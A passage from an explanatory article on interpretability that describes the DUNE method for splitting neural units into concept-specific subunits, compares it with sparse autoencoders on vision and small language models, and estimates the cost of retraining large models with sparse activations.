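2. For each of them, compute how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying its activation by the connecting weight.
3. Group inputs with similar patterns of contributions.
4. Create one subunit for each group. It receives the weights that matter mainly for that group, and all subunits share the remaining weights equally.

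Suppose a unit has the weights (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) and responds to dogs through the first input and to violins through the second. The third input is active for both. The dog subunit gets the weights (1.0, 0, 0.2) and the violin subunit (0, 0.8, 0.2):

| Image | Inputs | Original unit | Dog subunit | Violin subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0, 1) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Violin | (0, 3, 1) | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

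In DINOv2, DUNE made the units much more coherent without affecting accuracy. Bağcı and colleagues scored the similarity of the images that most strongly activate each unit, on a scale up to 100. The average was 36 for the original units, 57 for the best SAE and 65 for DUNE. DUNE's subunits were also 92% similar on average across three runs on the same data, compared with 87% for the most stable SAE. However, DUNE has no random starting weights, so its runs differed only through small variations in the clustering.

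The results for two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, were mixed. DUNE had the highest description score for one layer of Gemma when a threshold excluded weak activations. Some SAEs did better than DUNE in another test, where a language model had to pick out the one passage that did not activate a feature. The rankings also changed between layers and models.

DUNE's subunits are not sparse. Many are weakly active on a given input, some have negative values, and subunits of different units may represent the same concept. In the language models, Bağcı and colleagues split the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, not its hidden units, so the method depends on the hidden units to separate the concepts. The model adds the subunits together before using them, so later layers still receive the same mixed number. DUNE can show why a coordinate is active, but not that the model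 responds differently to the separate causes.

### What would it take to retrain a large model?

None of the methods above would make a large model's own computation sparse. That would require retraining the model, or at least continuing its training while gradually lowering k. The top-k models researchers have built for interpretability have at most about a billion weights, so estimates for frontier models are rough.

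The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many MLP units as a dense model with the same loss. In a standard transformer, about two thirds of the weights outside the token embeddings are in the MLP layers. If the same factor applied, a sparse version would need

1/3 + 8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.7

times as many weights. The factor comes from a very small model with only eight winners, and it could be quite different for a large model or a milder limit. Spark Transformer kept 8% of its units active with hardly any loss of quality and no extra width, but nobody has shown that its units are easier to read.

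Converting a finished model might take less compute than training a new one. Liu and colleagues put the simpler change to ReLU at up to hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. Top-k with a small k would interfere with the model's computation more than ReLU would. Developers would also have to repeat the later stages of training, which teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then repeat their safety tests.

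For a model already in use, it therefore makes sense to start with its strongest units, then add a transcoder for rare concepts or combinations of units and check the transcoder's features against a second seed and a random model. Training sparsity in is mainly an option for developers who are building a new model and can accept some loss of capability or a higher cost. Converting an existing model, even successfully, would produce a different model, and findings about its units might not apply to the original.
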